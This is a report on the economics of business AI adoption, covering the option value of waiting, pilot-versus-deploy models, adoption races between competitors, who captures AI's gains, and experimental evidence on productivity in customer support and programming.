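This argument holds only if later adopters take as long to redesign their organisations as early ones did. They may well be quicker, because they can follow working examples and hire consultants who have done it before. Early adopters also have to choose a design before anyone knows which one works. *Making AI Work*, a 2025 post in Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing, describes some organisations that were moving software engineers out of a central IT department and into teams with marketers and subject experts. These teams could finish in days projects that would once have taken months.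 Mollick calls this just one possible future for work. A firm that rebuilds its departments around it could find a year later that using agents requires a different arrangement, and would have to pay for a second reorganisation.

Start-ups may gain more from this mechanism than established firms that adopt early, because start-ups have no old processes to take apart. In BCG's *Making the Agentic Marketing Transformation a Reality*, the marketing chief of a beauty company describes racing to avoid losing ground to "agent-native beauty startups".

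### Data, staff and customers

Some advocates think the lasting advantage will be data. The business author Charlene Li (2026) describes a flywheel in which companies that use AI in their products collect feedback, use it to improve the system and so give customers a better experience. She thinks the effect is "nearly impossible to catch" once it has started.

The US insurer Travelers, for example, uses an AI assistant built with OpenAI to take the first call when a customer reports a claim. OpenAI reports that Travelers expects the assistant to handle about 100,000 calls in its first year. Travelers could learn from those calls where customers get confused, which questions the assistant answers badly and when a person should take over, while a competitor without an assistant would have no such calls to learn from.

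But a company benefits from the flywheel only if it records the failures and uses them to make changes. Each additional call probably also teaches it less, since the first thousand would reveal most of the common mistakes. Competitors have years of their own claims records, and a supplier that serves many insurers may build what it learns from one into the product it sells to the rest. The argument is stronger for unusual products, where a firm sees cases that nobody else sees, than for a standard office assistant.

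Some argue that early adopters can hire better staff because skilled people prefer to work where they can use good tools. This is plausible for younger workers, since early-career staff are the heaviest users of ChatGPT Enterprise. But trained staff can leave for a competitor, which gives followers a way to catch up. The job advertisements in Schubert's study show that firms do recruit for generative AI skills.

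Finally, an early adopter may use lower costs or faster service to win customers before its rivals respond. Li adds that customers' expectations rise while a slow firm waits. The early adopter keeps its advantage only if customers have a reason to stay after rivals catch up. A company that has moved its payroll to a new provider is unlikely to move again soon, because switching is slow and risky. Even a one-year lead could therefore bring a payroll provider years of revenue. But a shopper who chose an online store for its better AI search can leave as soon as another store copies the feature.

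## When does it pay to wait?

A firm that adopts AI early may win customers, but it can't recover some of the money it spends, and next year's AI will probably be better. Long before ChatGPT, economists had worked out when a firm in that position should wait.

### The option value of waiting

Suppose a firm can spend $100,000 on a system whose lifetime gains are equally likely to be worth $180,000 or $60,000, and it will learn which in a year. If it invests now, it expects to make $120,000 − $100,000 = $20,000. If it waits, it will invest only if the gains will be $180,000, so it has a 50% chance of making $80,000. That is worth $40,000 on average, or about $36,000 today at a 10% discount rate. Investing now has a positive expected return, but waiting is worth about $16,000 more because the firm avoids investing when it would lose money.

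That $16,000 is the option value of waiting: what a firm gains by keeping open the choice to invest later, when it will know more. Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel analysed it in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986), and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck wrote the standard textbook, *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In the basic version, the value of a project grows on average but fluctuates, and the cost of investing stays fixed. The firm should invest only when:

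value of project ÷ cost = β / (β − 1)

Here β is the solution greater than 1 to ½σ²β(β − 1) + μβ − r = 0, where r is the discount rate, μ is the expected growth of the project's value and σ is its volatility. Suppose r is 10% a year and μ is 2.5%. With no uncertainty, the firm should wait until the project is worth 1.33 times its cost, because its value is growing. With volatility of 20% a year, the threshold rises to 1.9 times the cost, and with 40%, to 2.9 times. McDonald and Siegel likewise found that it could be reasonable to wait until the benefits were twice the cost.

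The argument for waiting has three conditions. The cost must be sunk, since a firm that could resell the system for what it paid would lose nothing by investing now. The firm must learn something useful by waiting, and the opportunity must still be there later. If a year's delay would cost the firm in the example more than $16,000, perhaps because a competitor would take some of its customers, it should invest now.

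AI spending only partly meets the first condition. A firm can cancel a licence when the term ends, but it cannot recover what it spent on training staff, connecting the tool to its systems or redesigning jobs. In the earlier example of an office assistant, the $360 annual licence was mostly recoverable in this sense, but the $500 one-off cost per person was not. The option value of waiting is therefore a strong argument against rushing into large-scale deployment but a weak one against taking out a monthly chatbot subscription.

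### Deploy, pilot or wait

In the classic theory, a firm either invests or waits. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) adds a third choice, a pilot, in a two-period model of AI adoption. The firm can deploy now, pilot now and decide later, or do nothing now and decide later. The values on the right of the table are invented to show how the model works.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
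| A | How valuable the use of AI is to the firm | 1 |
| k₀ | The firm's ability to use AI, such as its data, skills and checks | 1 |
| m₀ | The best AI available now, allowing for quality and price | 1 |
| M | The best AI available later, unknown today | 1.2 or 2.8, with equal chance |
| I | The sunk cost of full deployment | 1.5 |
| δ | What one unit of money later is worth now | 0.9 |
| d | Ability the firm gains by deploying | 0.2 |
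| ℓ | Ability the firm gains by piloting | 0.3 |
| p | Cost of the pilot | 0.1 |
| ρ | Share of later progress that a system deployed now picks up without a second full implementation | 0.2 or 0.8 |

In each period, using AI earns A × ability × quality of AI, before the cost of deployment. The three choices are worth:

Wait = δ × average of max(A k₀ M − I, 0)

Pilot = −p + δ × average of max(A (k₀ + ℓ) M − I, 0)

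Deploy = A k₀ m₀ − I + δ A (k₀ + d) [m₀ + ρ (average M − m₀)]

The "max" means that a firm which has not yet deployed can decline to do so if AI turns out badly.

If M is 1.2, a firm that waits does not deploy, because it would spend 1.5 to earn 1.2. If M is 2.8, it deploys and makes a profit of 1.3. The average profit is 0.65, which is worth 0.585 now.

A pilot raises the firm's ability to 1.3. Deploying then makes a profit of 2.14 if M is 2.8, and still makes 0.06 if M is 1.2. The average profit is 1.1, which is worth 0.99 now, or 0.89 after the cost of the pilot.

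A firm that deploys now loses 0.5 in the first period, since it earns 1 and pays 1.5. Later its ability is 1.2 and its system has captured some of the progress made since. Deploying now is worth 0.796 if the system captures 20% of that progress and 1.444 if it captures 80%. The pilot is therefore better than deploying a rigid system now and worse than deploying a flexible one. Piloting and deploying now are worth the same when the system captures about 29% of the progress.

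How much of the progress a firm picks up depends on what it buys. An office assistant that its supplier updates every few months may pick up most of it with no effort from the customer. A claims system may pick up little if its prompts, tests and staff procedures were all written for one AI model. Tewari calls a system "modular" if it can easily take a new model. His analysis leaves out the drawbacks of modularity, though he acknowledges that it can make a system slower, more expensive and more complicated.

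### Why better AI can be a reason to wait

Tewari's "waiting paradox" is that faster progress makes AI more valuable but can make deploying it today less attractive relative to waiting. Suppose the firm learns that future AI will be better than it thought, with M at either 1.7 or 3.3.

| Choice | M averages 2.0 | M averages 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.585 | 0.900 |
| Pilot | 0.890 | 1.475 |
| Deploy, capturing 20% of progress | 0.796 | 0.904 |
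| Deploy, capturing 80% of progress | 1.444 | 1.876 |

The extra progress makes every choice worth more. But a firm that deploys a rigid system gets only a fifth of that progress, while one that waits or pilots can install the better AI in full. Deploying the rigid system was clearly better than waiting, but the two are now almost equal. The flexible system is still the best choice, though its lead over the pilot has shrunk, and the break-even share has risen from 29% to about 55%.

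Greater uncertainty has a similar effect. If M were 1.0 or 3.0, with the same average of 2.0, the value of waiting would rise from 0.585 to 0.675 and that of piloting from 0.89 to 0.98. The value of deploying now would not change, because a firm that has already paid for its system gets the result whether M turns out high or low.

### How far the model supports patience

Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, which invests in AI and business software, and he says he may hold investments that these questions affect. His paper is theoretical and contains no data on firms. Its numbers, like those above, are illustrations, and some of its assumptions favour piloting.

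One assumption is that a pilot teaches the firm more than full deployment does. The example sets learning at 0.3 for the pilot and 0.2 for deployment, and the gap is wider in Tewari's baseline, 0.4 against 0.2. Tewari notes that deployment may teach more, because staff then use the system under real conditions. If a pilot taught the firm only 0.2, it would be worth 0.737, and even the rigid system would be a better choice.

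The calculation also assumes that the firm cannot replace a system it has outgrown. In practice, a firm with a rigid system could pay the 1.5 again later to install the new AI, and would do so if M turned out to be 2.8. With that option, deploying the rigid system now is worth about 0.899, slightly more than piloting.

The most important omission is competitors. Tewari accounts for them only by suggesting that a firm subtract a cost of delay from the value of waiting or piloting, and he leaves others to work out how rivals would respond to one another. In the example, deploying the rigid system becomes better than piloting once delay costs more than 0.094, or about 9% of what today's AI would earn the firm in one period.

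Levin and colleagues cite a forecast by BCG and OpenAI that car makers moving decisively on generative AI will gain up to 20% in revenue, while those that wait will lose up to 15%. Both companies sell AI or advice about it, and nobody has yet observed these outcomes. But if waiting cost even a small fraction of that 15%, it would rarely pay.

Finally, the case for waiting weakens as AI improves, because the firm gives up more profit each time it waits. Suppose today's AI were already at 2.0 instead of 1.0 and the firm expected the same further improvement. The firm would then make a profit of 0.5 in the first period. Deploying now would be worth 2.66 even if the system gained nothing from later progress, against 2.06 for a pilot and 1.35 for waiting. The decision therefore depends mostly on whether today's AI already earns enough on the given task, which can differ between departments of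 the same firm.

### BCG's "second mover" argument

Levin and colleagues agree that the first firms to adopt AI moved too early, but think that the time for waiting is over. They reason from three quantities. The cost of entry is what a firm pays to start using AI. Value realisation is how much of the technology's promise firms actually obtain. Differentiation is how far AI still sets a firm apart from its competitors. They combine them as:

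net reward = value realisation × differentiation − cost of entry

The reward for adopting AI is low at first, because the technology is expensive and works badly. It rises as costs fall and results improve, then falls once every competitor has the same thing. BCG places the peak in 2025–26 and expects "third movers", who adopt from 2027, to pay roughly what their competitors pay and get no advantage. By BCG's account, organisations were right to wait in 2022 but should no longer do so.

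Most of the evidence on cost is about token prices. BCG estimates that running a leading language model cost about $30 per million tokens in 2021, while a capable one cost under $2 by 2024 and costs $0.25 or less now, a fall of 99% in about five years. The lowest prices are probably for small models, which BCG says can now match what only the best models could do a year earlier. A firm's total bill can still rise, because agents use so many tokens. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) reports that agent requests on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to hundreds of AI models, used about 48,000 tokens on average, compared with about 9,500 for requests that involved neither agents nor coding.

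Falling token prices are a weaker reason to have waited than they appear, because tokens are a running cost. A firm that deployed in 2024 also pays today's lower price, provided that it can switch models. The savings from waiting come from sunk costs, so BCG's evidence on build times is more relevant. BCG reports that a system fit for a large company now takes three to six months to build, down from about eighteen, partly because firms can buy finished products instead of building their own.

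BCG's evidence on value realisation comes from a telephone survey of 555 chief executives and other senior managers in twelve European countries, carried out in April and May 2026. Among firms at an early stage, 10% reported that AI had affected EBIT by 3% or more, compared with 42% of those that had put AI into regular operation and 65% of those that had integrated it into their strategy. The survey compares shallow and deep users at one moment, so it does not show whether firms do better by starting in 2025 than in 2022 or 2028. The differences may also arise because profitable firms find it easier to integrate AI.

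The evidence on differentiation is the weakest. BCG argues that AI still sets firms apart because so few profit from it at scale, but it relies on the 5% figure from its 2025 study, which looks out of date since its September report. If success is spreading as fast as that report suggests, the peak could already be over by BCG's own reasoning. The 5% figure is also hard to reconcile with the claim that value realisation is near its maximum.

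BCG labels its three curves "directionally illustrative". The token prices and survey answers are data, but nobody measured the height of the curves or the date of the peak. BCG offers three signals that the peak is now: token prices, corporate spending on AI and the conviction of chief executives. Spending rose from 0.6% of revenue in 2024 to 0.8% in 2025, and companies expected it to reach 1.7% in 2026. About 90% of chief executives believed that agents would produce a measurable return that year. These figures show that companies were confident, but they could still have been wrong about the returns or the timing.

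BCG's ranking of departments is also an illustration, but it makes the useful point that the advantage from AI peaks at different times in different departments. BCG puts software development at its peak now, with two or three years before AI stops setting firms apart. Customer service has less time left because more firms have already adopted AI there. Finance, human resources and procurement are 18 to 36 months from their peak. A firm could accept this ranking and still wait in half its departments, though BCG advises it to start preparing data and systems there now.

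### Did firms hold back?

If the theory is right, the firms with the most at stake in an uncertain technology should have delayed some investment. *Awaiting the prompt?* (2026), by Priyank Gandhi and four co-authors, offers evidence that they did. Tewari reports that firms whose workforces were more exposed to generative AI reduced investment after a widely used AI assistant launched in late 2022. The researchers attribute this to firms using their option to wait, because they did not know what AI would cost, how well it would work or how it would affect competition.

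The finding fits the theory, but it covers investment in general, and the effect could have other causes. A firm might have cut spending on offices and equipment while buying AI subscriptions, which usually count as running expenses. Exposed firms may also have expected to employ fewer people and so to need less equipment or fewer buildings.

Borrowing also became more expensive for these firms. Gandhi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk*, studied US corporate bonds from 2021 to 2024. After ChatGPT's release, the extra interest that investors demanded over government bonds rose by nearly 0.08 percentage points more for each additional standard deviation of exposure to generative AI. That is about $800,000 a year on $1 billion of debt, which is probably too little to explain a large cut in investment. The study supports the uncertainty explanation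 more directly, because option prices began to imply larger share price swings for exposed firms and analysts' forecasts of their results diverged more. Their share prices also rose, so investors saw both a larger opportunity and a larger risk.

Two other studies make the evidence less clear. Reyes (2026), in *Uncertainty*, built an index of uncertainty about AI from more than 34,000 newspaper articles and estimated how the US economy responded when the index jumped. Hourly wages fell by about 0.1% and hours worked by nearly 0.2%, but employment and industrial production hardly changed. Reyes concludes that uncertainty about AI works mainly by weakening workers' bargaining position, rather than by leading firms to postpone hiring or investment. But his results don't include investment, so they don't directly contradict the Gandhi study.

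Borri and colleagues did look at investment, and found the opposite pattern. They measured how closely each US public company's share price followed the growth of AI use on OpenRouter. Companies one standard deviation higher on this measure went on to increase capital spending about 9% faster. But any company whose value rises with AI use scores high on this measure, probably including chipmakers and data centre operators, whereas the Gandhi measure is high for companies whose employees do work that AI might do. The Borri data are also more recent, since OpenRouter grew mostly in 2025 and 2026. Firms may have stopped waiting in the meantime, but neither study followed the same firms through both periods.

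### Does knowledge reach those who wait?

Waiting is useful only if the firm knows more at the end of it. A firm can gain some of that knowledge without adopting AI itself. It can read about a new AI model and its price on the day of release. Some of what early adopters learn also reaches other firms. Kapoor, a management professor at the Wharton School, points out that competitors can imitate a successful approach once it is visible. This probably helps explain the shorter build times that BCG reports.

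But published accounts are a biased sample, since suppliers and consultants have little reason to publicise projects that failed. A firm still has to use AI to learn how it fits its own work. In Tewari's model, a firm that waits gets better AI, but its own ability does not improve.

In the worked example, the choice between waiting and running a pilot depends on how much of what the pilot would teach the firm would reach it free if it waited. If all of it would, waiting is worth 0.99 and beats the pilot, because the firm gets the same knowledge without paying for it. The two are worth the same when about 80% arrives, and below that the pilot is worth more. Few firms can expect outsiders to supply four-fifths of what they would learn from a trial on their own work, though a small business that wants a standard bookkeeping tool might.

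A firm that waits for a court ruling knows roughly when it will have its answer, but a firm that waits for AI to become more certain does not, because each advance tends to raise new questions. Reyes argues that uncertainty about AI accumulates instead of resolving. Tewari's model assumes that the uncertainty resolves once and the firm then decides. A real firm that waits until 2027 will face the same choice again, with a better generation of AI expected in 2028. It can avoid waiting forever only by deciding in advance what AI must be able to do, and at what cost, before it will deploy.

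The same applies to pilots. Tewari advises firms to set, at the start, one condition for moving to full deployment and one for ending the pilot. He also recommends testing things that will still matter when the AI model changes, such as whether the firm can lawfully use its data, which cases need human judgement and how to measure the quality of the output. Kapoor similarly advises firms to run many pilots but not to commit early to one supplier, system or use. A pilot that only shows what the current model can do teaches the firm very little. In the example, a pilot that taught the firm nothing would be worth 0.485, and the firm would do better to wait.

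## Who keeps the gains when every competitor adopts?

A pilot can show a firm how well AI does the firm's work, but not how much of the gain the firm will keep. Suppose AI halves the time accountants need for a tax return, and every accountancy firm in a city can buy it. Sooner or later one firm will cut its fees to win clients, and the others will have to follow. The firms may then earn no more than before, even though the work takes less time.

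### A two-firm example

Two firms each make a profit of 10 a year. Adopting AI costs 2 a year. A firm that adopts alone can undercut its rival and take 4 of the rival's profit. If both adopt, neither takes profit from the other, and both pass all their savings on to customers through lower prices.

| Firm's own choice | Rival does not adopt | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt | 10 + 4 − 2 = 12 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
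| Do not adopt | 10 | 10 − 4 = 6 |

Each firm does better by adopting AI, whatever the other does. It earns 12 instead of 10 if the other holds back, and 8 instead of 6 if the other adopts. So both adopt and earn 8 each, although each would have earned 10 if neither had adopted.

Each firm's return is −2 compared with last year and +2 compared with staying behind while the rival adopts. Since each firm spent 2, its ROI is −100% on the first comparison and +100% on the second. The second figure is the right one for judging the decision, because a firm that cancelled the investment for failing to beat last year would see its profit fall to 6.

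Fear of falling behind can justify spending at most 4 in this example, the profit that a laggard loses. If adoption cost 5, a firm that adopted would earn 9 alone or 5 alongside its rival, and it would do better to stay out in both cases. A manager who argues for AI on these grounds should therefore estimate how many customers the firm would lose by not adopting. It may lose none by going without an internal tool that helps staff write emails faster.

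Now suppose competition is weaker and each firm keeps 3 of its gains. Each earns 10 + 3 − 2 = 11, which is 1 more than last year and 5 more than it would earn by staying behind. Customers get the rest of the gains.

### Adoption races

Firms also choose when to adopt, and the cost may fall while they wait. Reinganum (1981), in *On the diffusion of new technology*, analysed two firms in this position. An early adopter can profit at its rival's expense, but a patient firm pays less for the technology. Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, a survey of such models, sets out the assumptions about each firm's yearly profit:

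alone > both > neither > behind

alone − neither > both − behind

"Alone" is the profit of the only adopter, and "behind" is the profit of a firm whose rival has adopted without it. The other two are each firm's profit when both firms have adopted and when neither has. The second line means that adopting is worth more to the first firm than to the second.

Suppose the four profits are 24, 13, 10 and 6. Adopting then adds 14 a year (24 − 10) to the first firm's profit and 7 (13 − 6) to the second's. The one-off cost of adopting is 100 today and falls by about 26% a year, and the discount rate is 10%. A firm should adopt once the extra yearly profit matches what it would save by waiting, which is the interest on the cost plus the fall in the cost, or 0.4 times the current cost in this example. The first firm should therefore adopt when the cost reaches 35, after 3.5 years, and the second when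 it reaches 17.5, after 5.8 years.

Reinganum assumed that firms commit to their adoption dates in advance. Fudenberg and Tirole dropped that assumption in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985). If one firm plans to adopt after 3.5 years, its rival can do better by adopting slightly earlier. The first firm then has a reason to move earlier still, and the planned date keeps getting earlier until being first is worth no more than being second. In this example, the first adoption then comes after about 0.6 years.

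| Outcome | First adoption | Second adoption | Value to first adopter | Value to second adopter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither ever adopts | never | never | 100 | 100 |
| Dates fixed in advance | 3.5 years | 5.8 years | 112.5 | 101.2 |
| Dates can change | 0.6 years | 5.8 years | 91.7 | 91.7 |

The values are total future profits in today's money. The race leaves both firms worse off than if the technology had never existed, because the first adopter pays almost the full initial cost and the second is behind for five years.

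Not every market produces such a race. Riordan and Salant (1994), in *Preemptive Adoptions of an Emerging Technology*, found that when two firms compete purely on price, the race can wipe out the whole value of their profits, but this need not happen under other kinds of competition. Fudenberg and Tirole's result that the first and second adopters end up equally well off does not hold in general for more than two firms. Fudenberg and Tirole also showed that if the gain from going first is small enough, all firms can delay adoption. If a sole adopter in the example earned 20 instead of 24, both firms could wait and adopt together after about 8.6 years, and neither would gain by moving first.

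Uncertainty about whether a technology works also weakens the race to adopt it. In one of Hoppe's models, the first adopter reveals to everyone whether the technology works. The firms race if success is likely enough, but if it is unlikely, each prefers the other to go first, and the second adopter does better. The same industry could move from waiting to racing, since an AI system that nobody trusted in 2023 may be a safe purchase in 2026.

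The older evidence Hoppe reviews is mixed. A study of US newspapers in the 1960s found that where one of two local papers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt offset printing, which is consistent with competition speeding up adoption. But a study of computer-controlled machine tools in the UK found little evidence that the order of adoption mattered.

### Carr's argument and the replies

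Carr (2003) argued in the *Harvard Business Review* article *IT Doesn't Matter* that a resource gives a firm a lasting advantage only if it is scarce. Railways and electricity gave some early users an edge. At the turn of the twentieth century, for example, the largest American maker of nuts and bolts had its factory near Niagara Falls, close to one of the first large hydroelectric plants. Once every factory could plug into a grid, electricity became a common cost of business and no longer gave any firm an advantage. Carr thought information technology (IT) was reaching the same point.

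One of his examples is American Hospital Supply, a distributor that in 1976 let hospitals order electronically. For several years no competitor could match the system, and from 1978 to 1983 the company's sales grew by 13% a year and its profits by 18%. Then personal computers and packaged software made electronic ordering easy, and by about 1990 the company's executives regarded their ageing system as a burden.

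Carr advised firms to spend less on IT and to "follow, don't lead", letting impatient competitors pay for the experiments. He cited a consultancy's finding that the 25 large US companies with the highest economic returns spent 0.8% of revenue on IT, compared with 3.7% for a typical company. This is weak evidence, because the 25 may have been in industries that needed little IT. He also allowed for exceptions such as Wal-Mart and Dell, which had turned temporary technical leads into longer-lasting advantages in scale and brand.

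Two replies to Carr are especially relevant to AI. John Seely Brown, formerly chief scientist at Xerox, and the consultant John Hagel agreed that firms had overspent, but argued that the advantage had always come from the scarce ability to change how a business works, not from the equipment. They cited a McKinsey study that found a significant link between IT investment and productivity in only 6 of 59 industries. In those six, at least one company had changed its practices and forced its competitors to follow. Warren McFarlan and Richard Nolan of Harvard Business School pointed out that computers had become about ten million times faster in forty years, while trains became about six times faster in eighty years. A technology that keeps changing keeps creating new opportunities, and this applies at least as strongly to AI.

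Brynjolfsson, McAfee and colleagues (2007) tested the dispute with industry data in *Scale without Mass*. If IT had become like electricity, industries that used a lot of IT should have looked much like the rest. Instead, after 1996 they became more concentrated, and their firms' rankings by sales and market value changed more from year to year. Other changes in those industries could have contributed, but the pattern suggests that IT helped some firms pull ahead and that their lead was often temporary.

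Their two case studies show why another firm's use of technology is hard to copy. The pharmacy chain CVS found that 17% of prescriptions ran into problems at the insurance check, which its system performed after customers had left. It moved the check to drop-off and, because the step was built into its software, made the change at more than 4,000 pharmacies within a year. In 2000, Kmart began a $1.7 billion programme to adopt many of Wal-Mart's processes. By the end of 2001 it had written off $130 million of the related assets, and in January 2002 it declared bankruptcy.

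Carr's argument probably applies to an office assistant that every firm can license on the same terms. It applies less well to a process that a firm has rebuilt around AI, although competitors can copy parts of it.

### What firms do when they learn about their rivals

If fear of falling behind drives adoption, firms should adopt more when they learn that their rivals are ahead of them. Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025), in *The Innovation Race*, tested this in a Bank of Italy survey of firms with at least 20 employees. About 3,080 firms answered the relevant questions between February and May 2025. Each guessed what share of similar firms used AI or robots. The researchers then told a random half the share that the previous year's survey had found among firms of the same sector and size class. All the firms then said what they planned to adopt by 2027.

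Firms had underestimated their rivals' adoption by 24.6 percentage points on average. Those that received the correct figure raised their forecast of rivals' adoption in 2027 from 19.3% to 27.4%. Yet their plans for AI hardly moved:

| Planned use by 2027 | Without the information | Effect of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive AI | 48% | +2.1 points, not significant |
| Generative AI | 52% | −0.2 points, not significant |
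| Robots | 38% | +6.7 points, significant |

The AI result is imprecise, and the data are also consistent with an effect of up to 7.4 points for predictive AI or 5.1 for generative AI. The researchers suggest that many firms already planned to use AI, and that learning that rivals use it is less alarming when many are only experimenting. The figure firms received also combined AI and robots, so they couldn't tell how many of their rivals used AI.

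*Innovation without borders?*, by Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, reports a second experiment, on AI alone, with 3,316 firms in twelve EU countries in late 2025. Firms underestimated AI investment among similar firms in their own country by 14 percentage points. Those that received accurate figures planned to devote 10.13% of their investment over the next year to AI, compared with 8.33% for the rest. Each extra point in the share of domestic rivals that a firm expected to invest in AI raised its own planned AI share by 0.57 points. Expectations about foreign firms had no significant effect.

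So firms do respond to rivals, at least in their plans, and the pressure they feel doesn't come from overestimating how many rivals use AI. But these results don't prove that firms are afraid, because a firm may also reason that AI must be useful if similar companies are buying it. Baumann and colleagues found a stronger response in less concentrated domestic markets, which suggests that competition plays a part, though they could not fully separate the two motives.

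The response is also hard to reconcile with the theory. In the two-firm example, adoption is worth 2 whether or not the rival adopts, so news about the rival should not change a firm's eagerness to adopt. Under Reinganum's assumptions, adoption is worth less once the rival has adopted, so the news should make a firm less eager. Firms that become more eager either are learning about AI from their rivals or expect to lose more by being last than they would have gained by being first.

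### Where the gains have gone so far

Outsourced IT services are the clearest case of customers claiming the gains. Reuters' *AI Reshapes India's IT Services Sector Contracts* (2026) reports that clients of Tata Consultancy Services, Infosys and other large Indian firms are demanding steep price cuts. Some clients are reopening contracts before they end because AI changes the work faster than long contracts expire, according to Dhruvaraj's *AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle* (2026). The chief executive of the Indian firm Hexaware expects clients to ask for 20% to 25% off some existing work, but also expects new business to make up for it (中财网, *AI将IT服务价格压低25% 外包巨头加速业务转型*, 2026). Analysts at the brokerage Systematix are less sure about the timing. They say prices could come under more pressure in the near to medium term even as demand for AI projects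 grows (webindia123, *AI may deepen pricing pressure on Indian IT services*, 2026).

Consultants face the same demand. The Irish Times' *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients* (2026) describes companies pressing Accenture and the Big Four accountancy firms for savings, so some firms that advise others to adopt AI are having to share their own gains from it.

IT services are an extreme case, since the clients are large, know roughly what AI can do and often pay by the hour. But there are signs of lower prices in other industries too. In *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) found that US industries that use AI more intensively charge lower prices, partly because they spend less on labour and materials. This is a correlation, and prices in some of these industries might have fallen anyway.

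There is less evidence that adopters keep the gains as higher margins. *Competition in the age of AI* (2026), published on the OECD's AI site, finds no significant increase in market power among firms that adopted non-generative AI. Markups, the gap between price and cost, grew faster alongside AI-related patenting, which suggests that faster markup growth is linked more to developing AI than to using it. For generative AI, the paper identifies both openings for small firms and advantages for firms that are already capable. In *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) expect wider adoption to make industries less concentrated, though this is a prediction from a model.

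*AI Productivity and Labor* (2026), a review of the research, reports that most datasets up to 2025 show little economy-wide job loss or fall in wages, and that the effects are concentrated in entry-level jobs in occupations exposed to AI. But if staff finish tasks 15% to 50% faster, as the experiments in the review found, and are paid the same, the benefit has gone to someone else or to easier working days.

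AI suppliers are paid whether or not their customers profit. In the two-firm example, each firm spends 2, and any part of that spent on licence fees goes to a supplier even when both firms end up poorer. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) models what happens when computing becomes cheaper for the company that provides an AI model. The provider's profit and consumers' benefits always rise, but the firms that build on the model can lose. Cheaper fine-tuning (training the model further on a firm's own data) leads them all to spend more on quality, and the provider may charge them more to run the model. Their profits start to rise only once computing is cheap enough.

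### When a firm can keep its gains

The conditions that help an early lead last, such as unusual data and customers who rarely switch, also help a firm keep its gains. A firm also keeps more if its customers find it hard to compare prices and if it can change AI suppliers when one raises its prices.

How a firm charges also affects how much of the gain it keeps. Suppose an IT firm does a project in 100 hours, at a cost of $70 an hour, and bills $100 an hour. AI cuts the work to 75 hours.

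| Contract | Price | Labour cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $10,000 | $7,000 | $3,000 |
| With AI, billed by the hour | $7,500 | $5,250 | $2,250 |
| With AI, fixed price | $10,000 | $5,250 | $4,750 |
| With AI, fixed price cut by 25% at renewal | $7,500 | $5,250 | $2,250 |

Under hourly billing, the client gets the whole benefit at once and the firm's profit falls by a quarter, even before counting the cost of the AI. Under a fixed price, the firm keeps the saving until the contract is renewed. This helps explain why Hexaware is moving towards fixed-price contracts and why clients want to renegotiate early.

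What happens next depends on demand. At the lower price, the firm needs a third more projects to get back to its old profit of $3,000, and its staff now have exactly enough spare hours to do them. If lower prices bring in that much work, the firm is no worse off, apart from the cost of the AI. If clients want the same number of projects as before, the firm has work for only three quarters of its staff.

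## How much time do AI tools save, and where does it go?

The IT firm in that example finished its project with 25% fewer hours of work. Experiments have found savings close to that for some kinds of work and much smaller savings for others, and in one trial AI made people slower. Most of these experiments used tools that are now old, and few researchers tracked the effects of the saved time beyond the person who saved it.

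### Customer support

Companies log every customer support conversation, so an agent's output is easy to measure. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) covers 5,172 support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages, and compares agents who already had it with those still waiting. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved in both speed and quality, while the most skilled and experienced became slightly faster but did slightly lower-quality work. The paper's first draft dates from April 2023, so the assistant it studied is several generations old.

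Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, found much smaller gains at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. For four weeks in early 2024, the company gave about half of 5,940 recently hired agents, chosen at random, an assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Access cut the time agents took to identify the problem by 7.9%, but shortened the whole chat by only 1.1%. Customers rated the service slightly higher, but just as many came back within three days with the same problem.

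One reason for the small effect is that agents used the suggestions in fewer than 30% of chats. The researchers estimate that using the suggestions cut identification time by 27.6% and total chat time by 4.1%. With the assistant, the best-rated fifth of agents got lower ratings, and more of their customers came back for further help. Agents at Alibaba handle nearly three chats at once, and when the top performers used AI, they spent longer away from each chat.

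### Programming

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company, each of which gave a random subset of its developers an assistant that suggested code as they typed. Across 4,867 developers, those with the assistant completed 26% more tasks, equivalent to about 21% less time per task. The estimate is noisy, and the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) adds that less experienced developers gained more, and that updates to the code rose by only 14%. Tasks may therefore have become smaller, though the data are too noisy to tell.

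METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, got the opposite result with a different kind of developer. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers to do 246 tasks on mature software projects they had worked on for five years on average. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) lists possible reasons, including that the developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time cleaning up its code.

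That trial tested AI tools from early 2025. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026).

| Developers | Tools | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original 16 | Late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | Late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

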